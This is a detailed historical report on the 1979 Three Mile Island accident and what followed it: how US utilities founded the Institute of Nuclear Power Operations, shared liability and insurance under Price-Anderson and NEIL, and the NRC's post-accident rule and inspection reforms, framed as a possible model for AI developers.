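# Nuclear industry self-regulation and regulatory reform after Three Mile Island, and whether AI developers could do the same

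## Nuclear oversight before 1979 and the Three Mile Island accident

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water, and about half of its core melted. It was the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Very little radiation reached the public, but the accident changed how the country oversees its reactors. That year, the electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects their plants and rates them confidentially. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, overhauled its rules and inspections. Both arrangements have lasted more than forty years, although the NRC has been scaling back its oversight since 2025 and some new reactor companies have not joined INPO.

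The institute is an example of self-regulation, in which an industry sets up and pays for its own rules and inspections and no law requires companies to join. Because it has lasted so long, it is a possible model for AI developers. To judge whether they could build something similar after a serious incident, it helps to know what the nuclear industry was like before Three Mile Island.

### The utilities and their reactors

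In early 1979, dozens of electric utilities ran about 70 licensed reactors. (An operator here is a company that holds an NRC license to run a plant; the people at the controls are the crew.) Most operators were regional monopolies. A household in central Pennsylvania, for example, could not buy electricity from a rival company. In exchange for their monopolies, utilities accepted prices set by a state commission, normally high enough to cover their costs plus a return on their investment. Operators therefore seldom competed for customers and lost little by telling each other how to run plants better. They could also usually expect customers to pay for safety improvements if the state commission considered the expense reasonable.

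The utilities bought their reactors from four manufacturers. General Electric and Westinghouse led the market, with Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering behind them. Separate engineering firms designed much of the rest of each plant, so two plants with the same reactor could still differ considerably.

The industry had grown very fast. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) traces the boom in part to a 1963 contract in which General Electric sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it. The buyer belonged to General Public Utilities, the holding company that would later own Three Mile Island. Westinghouse responded with its own fixed-price offers. The two manufacturers lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such plants, but the offers attracted utilities, which had ordered 22 reactors between 1955 and 1965. They ordered 68 in the next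 three years and a record 44 in 1973. During the late 1960s, designs grew from 500 to 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had run a unit larger than about 200. The manufacturers extrapolated from smaller units, as they had done with coal plants.

Orders for new reactors then fell sharply. The 1973 oil crisis pushed up fuel prices and the cost of borrowing, while an economic slump held down demand for electricity. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors, and from 1975 through 1978 they ordered only 11 new ones. An organized antinuclear movement was also contesting licenses in hearings and in court. As Walker recounts, *Business Week* suggested in March 1978 that the industry might collapse within ten years. When the accident happened a year later, nuclear companies were already worried about their survival, and many had only a few years' experience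 running large plants.

### What the regulator looked at

Until 1975 the same federal agency promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for running the weapons program, encouraging a civilian industry and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010) judge in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these jobs proved incompatible within a single agency. One commissioner, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could end the new technology before it was established, and many of his colleagues agreed. In 1956 the agency approved construction of an experimental type of reactor near Detroit despite the reservations of its panel of outside experts.

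Its licensing procedure reflected the same hurry. A utility could start building once the agency had "reasonable assurance" that the finished plant would be safe. It could leave safety questions open until it applied for a second license, to load fuel and begin operation. Reviewers had to judge each application on its own because the technology was too young for general standards. Licensing plants this way was defensible, since only working plants could supply the missing knowledge. But it made the system depend on somebody collecting that knowledge once the plants were running.

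Congress split the agency in 1974, and the NRC took over its regulatory work on 19 January 1975. The NRC's first chairman, the former astronaut William Anders, promised that it would be neutral: "There'll be no pompons in our hands." The change was smaller than his promise suggests. Nearly all of the roughly 2,000 staff came from the old agency, as Walker notes, and the new law left unclear how much authority the five commissioners had over them. The commissioners worked in downtown Washington, at least half an hour's journey from their staff in suburban Maryland. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of reactor safety, had told the Senate that the reform would leave power with people who had performed badly. In January 1976 an NRC engineer, Robert Pollard, resigned and took a similar complaint to the television program *60 Minutes*. He was convinced that supervisors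 had dismissed safety concerns about the Indian Point plant near New York City.

The NRC put most of its effort into checking designs before it licensed them. Reviewers concentrated on a sudden break of the largest pipe in the cooling system, and assumed that a plant able to survive this could cope with smaller leaks. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, had already given reason to doubt this. It estimated that small leaks and ordinary equipment failures, made worse by human error, contributed more to the risk of a melted core than a large pipe break did. Yet crew training still got much less attention than equipment. Inspectors mostly visited from regional offices and spent much of their time on the operators' own paperwork. No office was responsible for studying mishaps at running plants and working out what they meant for other plants.

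### How the reactor lost its cooling

Three Mile Island's second unit was a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States. Uranium fuel in the core heats water to around 300°C, and very high pressure keeps that water from boiling. Pumps circulate it in a closed loop between the core and the steam generators, where it flows through thousands of thin tubes and heats a separate supply of water outside them. This second supply, the feedwater, boils, and its steam turns the turbine. The pressurizer, a tank of water and steam connected to the closed loop, cushions changes in pressure. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens and releases steam.

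A scram, the rapid shutdown of a reactor, stops the nuclear chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6% of full power at first and around 1% some hours later. This heat is enough to melt the core if water stops covering it.

The accident began at about 4:00 a.m. with what Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called an "extremely small and unimportant malfunction". The feedwater pumps stopped, probably because workers clearing a blocked water filter made a mistake. With nothing carrying away its heat, the closed loop grew hotter and its pressure rose. The relief valve opened after about three seconds and the reactor scrammed about five seconds later, both as designed. Backup feedwater pumps also started, but somebody had left valves shut in their pipes, and the crew took eight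 minutes to notice. Investigators later concluded that this delay distracted the crew but otherwise had little effect on the outcome.

The key failure was a relief valve that stuck open when it should have closed again after about ten seconds. A light on the control panel went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. No instrument showed the valve's actual position.

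Water and steam poured out of the top of the pressurizer, and the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which forced fresh water into the loop. These would have saved the core if the crew had left them running. But the control room had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so the crew judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which works when the loop is intact. With the pressurizer leaking from the top and steam forming elsewhere in the loop, the pressurizer filled up while the reactor emptied. The crew had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because a loop with no steam cushion is hard to control and easy to damage. Less than five minutes into the accident, they shut off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to a trickle.

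Over the next hour and a half, the loop lost more than a third of its water. The main circulation pumps began to shake as steam reached them, so the crew shut them off to prevent damage, the last at 5:41 a.m. The water then boiled away from the top of the core. A supervisor who had just come on shift suspected the relief valve, and at 6:22 a.m. the crew stopped the leak by closing a backup valve behind it. Steady cooling did not resume until evening. Nobody knew how bad the damage was until the 1980s, when cameras and probes inside the steel vessel showed that about half the core had melted and some 20 tons of it had run to the bottom without breaking through.

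The industry's own technical inquiry relied on instrument charts and computer records instead of people's memories. It found roughly two dozen contributing factors, and a small change in almost any one of them would have prevented all damage. In a talk that fall, *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, concluded that regulators should press for a few important remedies instead of demanding two dozen. A utility executive would prefer that, but Selby was right that some fixes can interfere with others. Since so small a change would have saved the reactor, one good piece of advice to the crew might also have been enough, and that advice already existed.

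### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an accident began the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also built by Babcock & Wilcox. The feedwater failed, the relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose and the crew cut back the emergency pumps. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about twenty minutes the crew worked out what was wrong and closed the backup valve. The core was not damaged.

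Several people recognized this danger before the accident, but their warnings never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. In November 1977, Babcock & Wilcox engineer Joseph Kelly asked the company to give its customers clearer instructions about leaving the emergency pumps on. Bert Dunn, who was responsible for the company's analysis of emergency cooling, repeated the request in February 1978 and warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. The proposal stalled between two departments over a technical question that nobody answered. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, independently worked out that the pressurizer level could mislead a crew during a small leak and sent his analysis to the manufacturer. NRC staff described the same hazard in an internal memo. NRC inspector James Creswell spent more than a year pressing concerns about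 Davis-Besse and finally reached two of the commissioners six days before the accident.

This is the strongest evidence that the industry had no means of learning from its own experience. Engineers at the manufacturer recognized the problem at the time and wrote down the right advice, although a brief fault at low power with no damage was easy to miss among the thousands of event reports that operators sent the NRC each year. The engineers had no reliable way to get their advice to the other companies running the same reactor design, and nobody at those companies had the job of looking for it.

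### What the inquiries found

Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979. The NRC also asked Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to lead an inquiry into its own conduct, and his group reported in January 1980.

The Kemeny Commission found that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not overridden it, but the Commission did not put most of the blame on the crew. Their training had met the NRC's requirements, but it had prepared them for normal operation and hardly at all for a confusing emergency. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and nothing distinguished the urgent ones from the trivial. A gauge that could have revealed the leak was on the back of the control panel. Metropolitan Edison,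 which operated the plant, had not passed on lessons from earlier valve trouble there, and its managers lacked the expertise to run a nuclear station well.

The commission was hardest on the NRC. Years without a serious accident had, it thought, turned into a belief that the plants were safe enough. The agency was preoccupied with licensing new ones, and its rules had become so bulky that operators took compliance for safety. The commission wanted fundamental changes in organization and practice at the NRC and, above all, in attitudes. (It also called on the industry to set and police standards of its own.)

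Rogovin's group reached much the same view from inside the agency. It found that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management, not hardware, and that hardly anyone was managing the NRC itself. It also estimated that a large part of the core would have melted if the leak had run for another 30 to 60 minutes, but cameras later showed that a large part had already melted.

*Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, compared eight investigations of the accident. Most blamed a combination of failed equipment, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. The investigators largely worked from the same records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent findings would be. The report's more damaging point is that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time and had not considered most of them important.

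### The radiation release

The Kemeny Commission estimated that the plant released between 2.4 and 13 million curies of radioactive gas, mostly xenon, which disperses quickly and does not build up in the body. Only about 15 curies of radioactive iodine, which builds up in the thyroid gland, escaped. The roughly two million people living within 50 miles received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with around 100 millirem a year from natural sources. The commission expected these doses to cause less than one additional cancer death, too few to detect among the hundreds of thousands that would occur in the same population anyway. It judged mental distress to be the main health effect. Steven Wing of the University of North Carolina and colleagues disputed the dose estimates in 1997, arguing that cancer rates downwind pointed to larger releases, but most other researchers have not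 found a convincing link between the accident and cancer.

The accident frightened the public far more than the radiation dose warranted. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. On the third day of the accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave the area within five miles of the plant, and well over 100,000 people left the wider region. The owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and faced a cleanup that took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Other utilities had reason to think the same could happen to them, and Selby said that fall that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life".

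## How the utilities founded the institute, 1979 to 1981

In April 1979, within weeks of the accident, the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade association, set up an oversight committee of eight senior executives to direct the industry's response. As Selby told his audience that fall, the committee had the utilities' shared research body open a Nuclear Safety Analysis Center to work out what had happened inside the reactor. A second committee, at a trade group that also included manufacturers, was more worried about how utilities chose, trained and checked their crews, and proposed a permanent institute for plant operations. The oversight committee accepted the idea and put two executives in charge of it: William Lee of Duke Power in North Carolina and Jack Pfister of the Salt River Project, a public utility in Arizona.

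The utilities decided to form the institute before the Kemeny Commission made its recommendations, although by summer they could probably guess what it would recommend. The commission's October 1979 report already called the institute "recently created" and suggested it as a home for the industry-run standards the commission wanted. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011), a set of slides by Wallace, a former nuclear executive, likewise says that industry leaders formed it in less than six months. The institute opened in December 1979, and some accounts treat it as the industry's response to the commission. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, places its creation two months after Kemeny's recommendations.

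The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980) is the best record of what the founders intended. It is the transcript of a briefing they gave the NRC's commissioners on 11 March 1980. Lee, by then the institute's chairman, said that he and others had seen the need in April and May of 1979. He admitted that until then "we had equated safety with compliance with regulation."

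An early *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* listed four jobs for the institute: writing industry-wide benchmarks for running a plant well, evaluating plants independently, coordinating help in emergencies and passing operating experience from one company to another. Nobody had been doing the last of these when the warning from Davis-Besse went astray. Under the plan that Lee described to the commissioners, the institute and the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center would each read every event report that operators filed with the NRC, and a report could be set aside only if both agreed. If a report held a lesson, each operator would have to state in writing what it had done in response, and the institute's evaluators would then check the answer at the plant.

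### An admiral and an $11 million budget

The board considered 107 candidates for president and chose Eugene "Dennis" Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the USS Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine. The American Nuclear Society's *Remembering the 100th Birthday of Vice Admiral Wilkinson* says that he was 61 and had not looked for the job. His successor, Zack Pate, had also commanded nuclear submarines and had worked as a special assistant to Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the navy's reactor program, according to a Naval Submarine League biography.

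The navy connection mattered because the navy already ran the kind of inspections the utilities now wanted. Wilkinson had helped set up its formal inspection teams in about 1966, and he told the commissioners that a team gets a lot better by its nineteenth visit, which few utility executives could have said from experience. He also wanted each of the institute's teams to include someone on loan from an operator, who would help assess other companies' plants for a year or two and then bring what he had learned back to his own company.

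When Wilkinson briefed the NRC, he had 36 people, 11 of them on loan, and hoped for about 200 by the end of the year. His teams had finished one trial evaluation and were about to start a second, at the Farley plant in Alabama. After an incident at the Crystal River plant in Florida on 26 February, institute staff were on site the next day, and the plant's owner asked the institute to help investigate.

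The institute's budget for 1980 was $11 million, and the operators split it by a formula. A company owed one point for joining, one for each plant site and half a point for each reactor, at about $39,000 a point. A company with two reactors on one site therefore paid about $117,000. Reactor size made no difference, except for very small plants. Companies still building their first plant could also join.

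By the day of the briefing, 54 of about 64 eligible companies had paid. Several others had called to say the money was coming, and none had refused. The rest followed, and the institute's members then included every utility with a nuclear plant, whether owned by shareholders, a city or a rural cooperative. The dues were tiny compared with the cost of running a reactor, and a company that stayed out would have had to explain itself to the NRC, its bankers and its neighbors a year after Three Mile Island.

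The founders had not yet settled on the secrecy that the institute later adopted. Wilkinson told the commissioners that he expected evaluation results to go on the public record. Lee qualified this, saying that the institute would report to the operator, which would decide whether to publish. Every utility he had talked with said it would publish.

### Hostages of each other

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first full account of how the institute changed the industry. The title refers to the usual explanation for why the utilities cooperated, which is that a serious accident at one plant endangers every utility's license to operate. Even a utility that runs its own plants perfectly can lose its business because of another's mistake, so it has a selfish reason to care how the others run theirs.

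An accident at one plant could harm the other operators through their shared reputation, new regulation or a bill for damages. These harms differ a good deal in size and timing, though people often treat them as one.

The public did not distinguish much between one utility's reactors and another's. The oil spill commission later drew the same lesson for drilling companies, concluding that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). It is less clear how much the accident itself hurt the other utilities. Wallace lists 100 plants canceled after Three Mile Island, but orders had collapsed years earlier for financial reasons, and utilities might have canceled many of those plants anyway.

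Harsher regulation was a more immediate worry. New NRC rules would apply to well-run and badly run plants alike, and by March 1980 they were arriving quickly. Lee ended his briefing by complaining about how many bulletins, orders and deadlines there were. He said one draft plan would take an estimated 13,000 man-years and occupy the same scarce engineers who were supposed to be keeping the plants safe. He hoped the NRC would someday treat the institute's benchmarks like the mechanical engineers' code for pressure vessels, which the agency accepted in place of its own rules. The NRC's chairman, John Ahearne, replied that the law required the agency to do its own work until it had formally found that something else met the legal requirements. Commissioner Peter Bradford was warier and warned that industries regulating themselves sometimes end up protecting the lowest common denominator.

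### The bill for someone else's accident

Operators also share liability directly under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The act guarantees that some money will be available for accident victims and, in return, limits the companies' liability.

The part that ties operators together is the retrospective premium, a payment that the law demands from every reactor operator after a major accident at any one plant. It works in this order today:

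1. The owner of each plant site buys $500 million of private liability insurance, which pays the first claims.
2. If the damage to the public exceeds $500 million, the law divides the excess equally among all commercial reactors of 100 megawatts or more, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. It makes no difference who ran the plant that failed.
3. No reactor's share can exceed about $158 million per accident. Operators pay in installments of at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023), so the full amount would take seven years to collect.
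4. If a court finds that the damage may exceed even this, each operator can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. Beyond that, Congress has to decide whether to provide further relief.

Suppose an accident did $2.4 billion of damage to the public. Private insurance would pay $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors in the pool would pay the remaining $1.9 billion, or $20 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $200 million even if the accident happened at another company's plant. The pool would hold at most about $15 billion. Operators cannot opt out by insuring themselves some other way, because the statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires all licensees to have this coverage.

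Under the shared layer of insurance that Congress added in 1975, an operator in 1979 could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident. With about 70 licensed reactors, the layer came to roughly $350 million, on top of $140 million in private insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) puts the total for claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island at about $71 million, with the last lawsuit ending in 2003. That was about half of the private coverage, so the other operators never owed a retrospective premium for the accident.

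### An invented example

A made-up example shows why operators might want to inspect one another. One operator can save $10 million a year with a shortcut, perhaps by putting off maintenance, but the shortcut raises its annual chance of a major accident by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost that operator $2 billion and all the others together $20 billion in closed plants, new rules and lost business.

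The operator's own expected loss is 0.1% of $2 billion, or $2 million a year. The shortcut saves it $10 million a year, for a net gain of $8 million, so it takes the shortcut. The other companies' expected loss is 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million a year. For the industry as a whole, the shortcut costs $22 million and saves $10 million, a net loss of $12 million a year. The operator is free-riding because it benefits from other companies' precautions while skimping on its own.

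Without inspections, the other operators probably never learn about the shortcut, and they could do little about it without some kind of penalty. If inspectors always find the shortcut, any penalty worth more than $8 million a year makes it unprofitable. If they find it only half the time, the penalty has to be worth more than $16 million. The penalty could be a fine, a higher insurance premium, or a chief executive's embarrassment in front of other chief executives, if it bothered him enough.

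This also explains why a company might agree to let outsiders inspect its own plant. Suppose every operator takes the same shortcut. Each gains $8 million a year from its own shortcut but loses, on average, $20 million from everyone else's, so each would be $12 million a year better off if all of them stopped. Any single company would still do best if everyone else submitted to inspection and it did not, so the bargain depends on nearly everybody joining.

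The example assumes that the operator knows about the risk and accepts it, but many risks are oversights, like the shut valves in the backup pipes at Three Mile Island. An inspector who finds an oversight may only have to point it out.

### The insurer that the operators own

The accident also revealed a gap in the utilities' insurance. When a reactor is out of service, the utility has to buy electricity elsewhere, often at a much higher price, and existing policies did not pay for it. The utilities responded by creating their own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL).

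Under the terms Lee and his colleagues described in March 1980, NEIL would start paying six months after an accident, at $2 million a week for a year and then $1 million a week for another year. It would pay at most about $156 million per accident, for a premium of about $1.7 million a year per reactor. Bradford called the six-month wait "a whale of a" deductible. Selby answered that a shorter wait would make the premium unreasonable, and that banks would lend to a utility that was due to receive the payments later.

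Insurance of this kind can make companies less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness its coverage encourages. In the invented example, a policy that paid half of the $2 billion loss would cut the operator's expected loss from $2 million to $1 million and make the shortcut more attractive. A mutual insurer such as NEIL has good reason to prevent such carelessness, because its customers own it and cover its losses. NEIL could also demand retrospective premiums of its own after an accident. One executive at the briefing said he wanted to be "sure that my colleagues are just as good as I am" because he could face such a demand.

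The obvious solution was to insure only members of the institute, but accounts disagree about when NEIL began doing so. In the fall of 1979, Selby said the industry expected to make participation in the institute a condition of the new insurance. James Ellis, who ran the institute until 2012, included an ultimatum making membership mandatory in a slide about how the system really works. His account matches the 1979 plan better than it matches what the operators did next.

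By March 1980 they had dropped the membership requirement from NEIL's first terms. Lawyers had advised that forcing companies to join the institute to buy insurance might break antitrust law. Pfister told the commissioners that the buyers would all happen to be members, but that a company would not have to join to get a policy. Ahearne and another commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, were surprised, since both had understood the link to be much closer. Lee said that NEIL had agreed "in concept" to make the connection later.

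NEIL did later require operators to be active members of the institute, or to tell NEIL promptly that they had left and show how they would get equivalent oversight. The requirement came into force after March 1980 and was in place by January 2011, when the oil spill commission described it in *Changing Business as Usual*. No operator had ever tried the alternative to membership, and the commission thought that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing coverage from one that did. NEIL also charged lower premiums to plants that the institute rated highly. The insurance link came too late to have caused the founding, although the promise of one may have encouraged some companies to sign up.

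NEIL coverage provides much more leverage over operators now than it did in 1980, when NEIL sold only coverage for replacement power, which an operator could do without. After the accident, the NRC began requiring operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up a damaged site. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per reactor site, and NEIL is the only company that sells this insurance. An operator that lost its NEIL policy would have trouble meeting the terms of its license.

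### Testing the explanation

The dates and the amounts do not fit the argument by Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, that shared liability created the institute in 1979. He says the accident made operators realize that Price-Anderson had turned them into one another's insurers, a "suicide pact", and that they reacted immediately. He is right, however, that an American plant would now struggle to get insurance outside the institute.

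The shared layer had existed since 1975, but the utilities did not found the institute until four years later. An earlier financial tie had not led them to inspect each other either. According to *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*, American operators had owned a mutual insurer for damage to their plants since 1973.

The 1979 retrospective premiums were also too small to give the industry, on their own, a financial reason to stop the invented operator's shortcut. If the premium were the only thing an accident could cost the other companies, their combined loss would be at most about $350 million, and 0.1% of that is $350,000 a year. Adding the operator's own $2 million gives an expected loss of $2.35 million a year, well below the $10 million that the shortcut saves. At today's maximum of about $15 billion, the other companies' expected loss would be $15 million a year, enough to make inspection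 worthwhile on liability alone. Shared liability is therefore a poor explanation for why the utilities founded the institute, though it is a decent reason for operators to keep it now.

Most of the $20 billion in the example would therefore have to come from reputation and regulation. Lee's answer at the briefing points to regulation. When Gilinsky asked how closely NEIL would tie its coverage to the inspections, Lee replied that operators would follow the institute's recommendations regardless, because the NRC's reaction to a company that ignored them would affect, among other things, the company's ability to borrow. Lee was talking to the NRC and had reason to flatter it, but he also spent part of the meeting complaining about the agency's demands, which suggests that his concern about them was real.

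Both dangers existed before 1979, and an accident in 1976 would also have frightened the public and brought new rules. The operators acted after Three Mile Island because it made them think an accident was more likely. Until then, American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years without a major accident, by Wallace's count, and executives could tell themselves that the risk was negligible. If the hypothetical shortcut added 0.001% a year to the chance of an accident instead of 0.1%, the industry's expected loss would fall from $22 million to $220,000, and nobody would pay for inspectors to look for it.

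Exposure explains why the utilities wanted an institute, but not how they managed to build one within a year, when each company would have preferred to let the others do the work. Ellis gives much of the credit to William Lee, and it probably helped that someone so senior in the industry asked the others to join. There were also few utilities to recruit, they competed little for customers, and they could hire people from the navy, which already knew how to inspect reactors. Joining was easy too, but taking orders from the institute was harder, and Wallace notes that some members challenged it during its first five years.

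## How the NRC changed its rules and inspections, 1979 to 1990

While the utilities were setting up the institute, the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses, so companies with nearly finished reactors had to wait. In February 1980 it resumed licensing reactors to load fuel and test at low power. It issued the first new full-power license that August, seventeen months after the accident, to the second reactor at North Anna in Virginia. Walker and Wellock count more than 40 others over the next nine years. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had been down for refueling when the accident happened, did not restart until 1985.

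The licensing pause gave the NRC considerable leverage over the waiting companies. A utility with a finished reactor was paying interest on it but selling no electricity, so it had a strong reason to accept new requirements quickly. Imposing requirements on the roughly 70 reactors that already had licenses was harder, because the NRC had to do so separately for each one.

### The Action Plan

In May 1980 the NRC published its Three Mile Island Action Plan (NUREG-0660), which combined recommendations from the Kemeny, Rogovin and other inquiries. It covered crew training, plant design, emergency planning and the agency's own management. Selby had asked regulators to press for a few important remedies, but the NRC's detailed count came to 369 items.

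The staff ranked the items by safety benefit, the work required and how soon each could be done. A few years later they rated the unfinished items and the agency's other open safety issues as high, medium or low priority, or not worth pursuing. This time they estimated how much radiation exposure each fix would prevent and compared that with its cost.

The plan itself did not require companies to do anything. On 31 October 1980 the agency sent every operator a shorter document, NUREG-0737, which listed the items the commissioners had approved so far, with deadlines. Most had already gone out in earlier letters. In the covering letter, *Post TMI Requirements, NUREG-0737 (Generic Letter 80-90)* (1980), NRC licensing director Darrell Eisenhut gave companies with running reactors 45 days to confirm that they would meet the deadlines. A company that could not meet one had to propose a new date,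 justify the delay and explain how it would stay safe in the meantime. The NRC would then turn these commitments into legal orders where it thought necessary. For a reactor still waiting for its license, any item due before the license date became a condition of getting one.

The Maine Yankee plant shows how long this could take. In the spring of 1982 the NRC wrote to all operators twice more, asking about items due from July 1981 onward, and Maine Yankee's owner answered in letters that ran until November. The NRC's *Order Confirming Licensee Commitments on Post-TMI Related Issues* (1983) followed in March, four years after the accident. It covered 17 items, and the company considered 15 of them finished or in need of no changes. The company had installed a monitor for radioactive gas leaving the plant, but the monitor had defective parts, so the NRC moved the deadline for that item from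 January 1982 to June 1983. The order took effect immediately, and requesting a hearing would not suspend it. It also required the company to maintain the finished items.

The NRC eventually recorded an outcome for all 369 items in the Action Plan. It classed 83 as licensing issues and 286 as safety issues. Of the safety issues, it imposed requirements for 84 through NUREG-0737 and issued a rule or guidance for another 66. It folded 46 into other issues, closed 69 without issuing anything and dropped 21. By the agency's own accounting, about half of the safety issues led directly to new requirements or guidance. That is a lot of change for any regulator, but much of the Action Plan never became a requirement.

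### What changed at the plants

The NRC had begun stationing resident inspectors at some plants shortly before the accident. Afterward it assigned at least two to every site. A resident inspector has an office at the plant, walks through the control room and pump rooms, and can hear about a broken valve the same morning. Two people cannot check much of a plant with hundreds of workers, but they can tell whether its managers fix problems.

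The crews' training changed too. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* puts the old pass mark for a crew member's license exam at 70%. Nobody had programmed the simulator on which the Three Mile Island crew trained to reproduce anything like the accident they later faced. The NRC raised the pass mark to 80% and, from October 1981, made candidates show what they could do on a simulator, a working copy of a control room run by a computer. It also required training in how to limit the damage once a core starts to melt. (The institute's accreditation of training programs grew up alongside these requirements.)

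Every shift also got a shift technical advisor, an engineer whose job was to stand back from the controls and work out what was happening. It made sense to add someone with a fresh view, because the person who suspected the relief valve at Three Mile Island was a supervisor who had just arrived. In 1985 the NRC let one person serve as both advisor and senior crew member if they had the right education. This gave the engineer real authority in the control room, but made them less detached from the crew's work.

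Control rooms got a direct indication of whether the relief valve was open, and better ways to tell whether water still covered the core. In his 1980 letter, Eisenhut warned that the new indicators could clutter the panels, and suggested moving less important ones elsewhere. His later supplement, *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements. Requirements for emergency response capability*, set out how operators should review the whole design of their control rooms and install a safety display, which gathers the few most important readings on one screen so that a crew facing 100 alarms can look there first.

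Emergency planning caused the most trouble. A 1980 rule required every operator to have a plan for protecting people within 10 miles of its plant, including by evacuation, and to work it out with state and local police, fire and civil defense authorities. The plan also had to deal with contaminated food and water within 50 miles. Operators and local officials had to practice the plans in regular exercises, which the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluated.

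The NRC could not force states to take part in emergency planning, so a governor who opposed a plant could try to block it by refusing. New York did this with the Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that nobody could evacuate the island in a serious accident. The plant got a license for low-power testing, but its owner eventually agreed not to operate it in return for concessions from the state. Massachusetts tried the same with Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire. Governor Michael Dukakis decided to do this largely because of the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, which spread radioactive material across much of Europe. In 1988 the NRC adopted a "realism rule", under which it assumed that state officials would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. This allowed the NRC to evaluate a plan written by the utility alone, and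 it licensed Seabrook on that basis in 1990.

### What changed inside the agency

In 1979 the NRC set up an office to analyze mishaps at operating plants. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer who had warned Babcock & Wilcox about misleading pressurizer levels. The office looked for patterns across plants, and because it did not license reactors, it had no past approvals to defend. The institute and the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center were reviewing the same event reports, but after Davis-Besse some duplication was probably worthwhile.

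Kemeny's commission had wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners. President Carter kept the five, but in a 1980 reorganization he gave the chairman control over the staff's daily work and the power to act alone in an emergency. That same year, Congress raised the maximum fine per violation from $5,000 to $100,000. A long shutdown cost a utility far more than that, so the embarrassment of being fined may have mattered more than the money.

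The NRC also started grading plants. Every year or two, its staff gave each plant a 1, 2 or 3 in areas such as operations, maintenance and security. Inspectors could spend less time on areas graded 1 and should spend more on areas graded 3. Unlike the institute's grades, the NRC's were public, so investors and state commissions could read them. Walker and Wellock report that industry officials came to dislike the grades and complained that they were arbitrary and inconsistent.

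### How hard each reform would be to undo

These reforms took different legal forms, which determine how they can be changed. Only Congress can repeal a statute. The NRC can change a rule, but it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will hold up in court. It can amend a license condition or an order one plant at a time, often at the operator's request. It can change its own practice with an internal decision.

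| Reform | What fixed it in place |
| --- | --- |
| Higher fines | Statute, 1980 |
| Chairman's powers | Presidential reorganization plan with the force of a statute, 1980 |
| Emergency plans and exercises | Rule, 1980 |
| Simulators and license exams | Agency requirements at first, then a rule in 1987, after a 1982 statute told the NRC to set training standards |
| New instruments and control-room reviews | Orders and license conditions |
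| Shift technical advisor | Orders and license conditions, with a 1985 policy statement on combining jobs |
| Resident inspectors | Rule for their access to the plant, agency practice for their number and hours |
| Office analyzing operating events | Agency practice, though a 1983 rule governs the reports that operators must send |
| Plant grades | Agency practice |

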